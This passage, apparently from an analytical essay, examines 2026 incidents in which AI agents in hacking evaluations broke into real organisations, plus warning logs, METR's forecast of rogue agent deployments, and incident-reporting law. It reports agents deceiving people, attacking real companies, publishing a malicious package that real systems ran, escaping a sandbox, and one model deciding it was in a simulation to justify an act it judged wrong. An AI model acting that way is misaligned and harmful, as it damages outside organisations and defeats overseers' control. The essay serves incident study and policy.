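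The conditions were also very different from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The task was to hack something, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI thinks this pushed agents towards misconduct, although some misbehaved even with correct instructions. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

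The 8% is more useful to someone planning another hacking test of the same kind. If the rate held and the runs were independent, 20 more runs would have about an 82% chance of producing at least one such incident:

1 − (112/122)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

That is a strong reason to change the test, even for someone who thinks the figure irrelevant to ordinary users.

### Breaches that nobody noticed for three months

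On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its hacking tests for runs in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access when in fact it did.

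In the most serious case, an older model, Opus 4.7, was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in that run, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

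These transcripts would look damning in an inquiry's list of ignored warnings, but apparently nobody read them for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look, but its staff already knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. In April, a reviewer would have had to pick internet access out of a long list of things that might go wrong. It is fairer to ask why neither firm tested for an internet connection before the first run, since the whole exercise assumed there wasn't one. Anthropic concedes that careful checks of this kind would have helped.

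Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the break-ins. That rate is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins at real organisations across many tests, while AISI also counted failed attempts, in one exercise with open internet access. A critic could therefore accurately quote AISI's figure while a company accurately quoted Anthropic's.

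Disclosure dates can also mislead. When AISI's report came out in early August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, began his note on it with "It happened again." The law firm Lowenstein Sandler had been more cautious about the first two disclosures, arguing in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic's disclosure came so soon after OpenAI's because OpenAI's had prompted Anthropic's search. An investigator who plotted incidents by disclosure date would see a sudden wave in July, although the incidents had begun by April.

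### The best case on each side

Critics of the companies can point to a warning published before the breach. In May 2026 METR released its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such a deployment very robust, but expected this to change substantially within months. OpenAI had received a draft a week before publication.

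This was much more specific than a general complaint that AI is dangerous, because it named the kind of system, the kind of place and a rough period. But it did not mention hacking tests or attacks on other companies, and "plausibly" could mean 10% or 60%. If the summer had passed quietly, METR could have said that the danger was still plausible. Because the forecast can't be scored, it is weak evidence of METR's foresight, even though something like it happened.

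The critics have a better case in AISI's incident than in OpenAI's. By 21 July the public knew that agents in a hacking test had attacked an outside company. Anthropic, with the same information, started its review on 23 July. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, using internet access that AISI had given them. A few days' delay would have done little harm, and Anthropic's response shows what a careful organisation could do in the time available. AISI admits that it did not revisit its decision about internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

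OpenAI's disclosure showed what agents might do once they had internet access, which made it more relevant to an open test. In AISI's defence, four days is not long for a government body, and AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert. Its staff may also have thought the lesson did not apply, because OpenAI had described an escape from a closed sandbox and their own test was meant to be open.

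Those who doubt that warnings were ignored can reply that many alarms about AI did not come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Managers who remember such cases have a reason to discount the next alarm. The GPT-2 case should be counted, even though the delay may have done some good and experience from 2019 is a poor guide to agents that can find unknown flaws in software. An inquiry that lists METR's report among the ignored warnings should also list the failed forecasts from the same year, which nobody seems to have compiled.

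### Records to keep before the next incident

Records made at the time could settle most of these disputes. A company could log each warning as it arrives, with the date, the author, what it predicts and by when, how likely the author thinks it is, who read it, and what they decided. The log should include warnings that came to little. METR (2026) gives an example from its own security. Attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, and others probed its systems in May. Neither incident did much damage, but METR treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

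Company lawyers may object that such a log would give anyone who sues a list of ignored warnings. But if the log included every alarm rather than a selection, it would also show how many similar warnings led to nothing, which is the best defence an employee who dismissed one could have.

A company should also decide beforehand which events require action. OpenAI is now specifying who may stop a test and drafting triggers for escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. The alert of 27 June would have met at least one of these triggers, since responders had found the message board. That is unsurprising, because OpenAI is drafting the triggers after studying the breach. A rule that covered only escapes from a sandbox would have missed AISI's incident, in which no agent tried to escape.

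Keeping every transcript may be too expensive, but a random sample would cover common signs. If a company kept 1% of 141,006 runs, it would have about 1,410. A sign that appears in 2% of runs would turn up about 28 times, enough to estimate roughly how often it occurs. Events as rare as Anthropic's break-ins would probably not turn up in the sample, so the company would have to search for them separately and keep every case it found.

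Some reviewers should judge the decisions without knowing how they turned out. OpenAI could give outside security engineers 20 alerts from its spring tests, including the one of 27 June, and ask which tests they would have stopped. This would be an imperfect check, because many engineers have now read about the 27 June alert. Such reviews would work better if companies ran them routinely, before anyone knew which alert would become well known.

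### What laws and proposals would preserve

Reporting laws mostly cover events that have already caused harm. As enacted in 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the message board it noticed in May or the alert of 27 June. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details of the breach, according to CyberScoop.

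*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for the "chain of events" behind an incident and an analysis of its root causes. The EU had not said how to do the analysis or what information to base it on. Investigators also build a chain of events backwards from the harm, so it would leave out similar chains that ended without harm.

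Public databases preserve even less. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the break-ins to between April and July. It does not mention that Anthropic found them only in late July, or how many runs it had checked. Someone relying on the summary could easily assume the company had known since April.

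*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes sorting the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, including its training data; its context, such as a malicious instruction; and its reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. Anthropic's case shows why investigators would need all three. The false statement about internet access was part of the context, but the models reasoned about it differently. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while an internal research model stopped. Investigators could not have learned of this difference from network logs alone. The paper therefore recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. It adds that voluntary databases usually lack the agent's written reasoning because companies consider it sensitive.

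METR's proposal would give outside researchers more access. They could rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. METR's main questions are why the agents misbehaved and whether the planned fixes would work. An inquiry into ignored warnings would also have to ask what managers knew and when.

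Voluntary access also creates a selection problem. Any of the four companies in METR's study could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, including the one with the worst record, so readers cannot tell how typical the remaining companies are. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. It says it stands by its conclusions.

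Some people therefore want compulsory investigations. The reader of METR's report who wanted access like that of transport accident investigators also suggested that the law require it once an incident passed a set level of severity. A board with such powers could demand the staff records missing from OpenAI's published report. But a severity threshold would limit the board to cases that ended badly, so it would also need the power to collect a random sample of ordinary tests, including from companies that had reported nothing.
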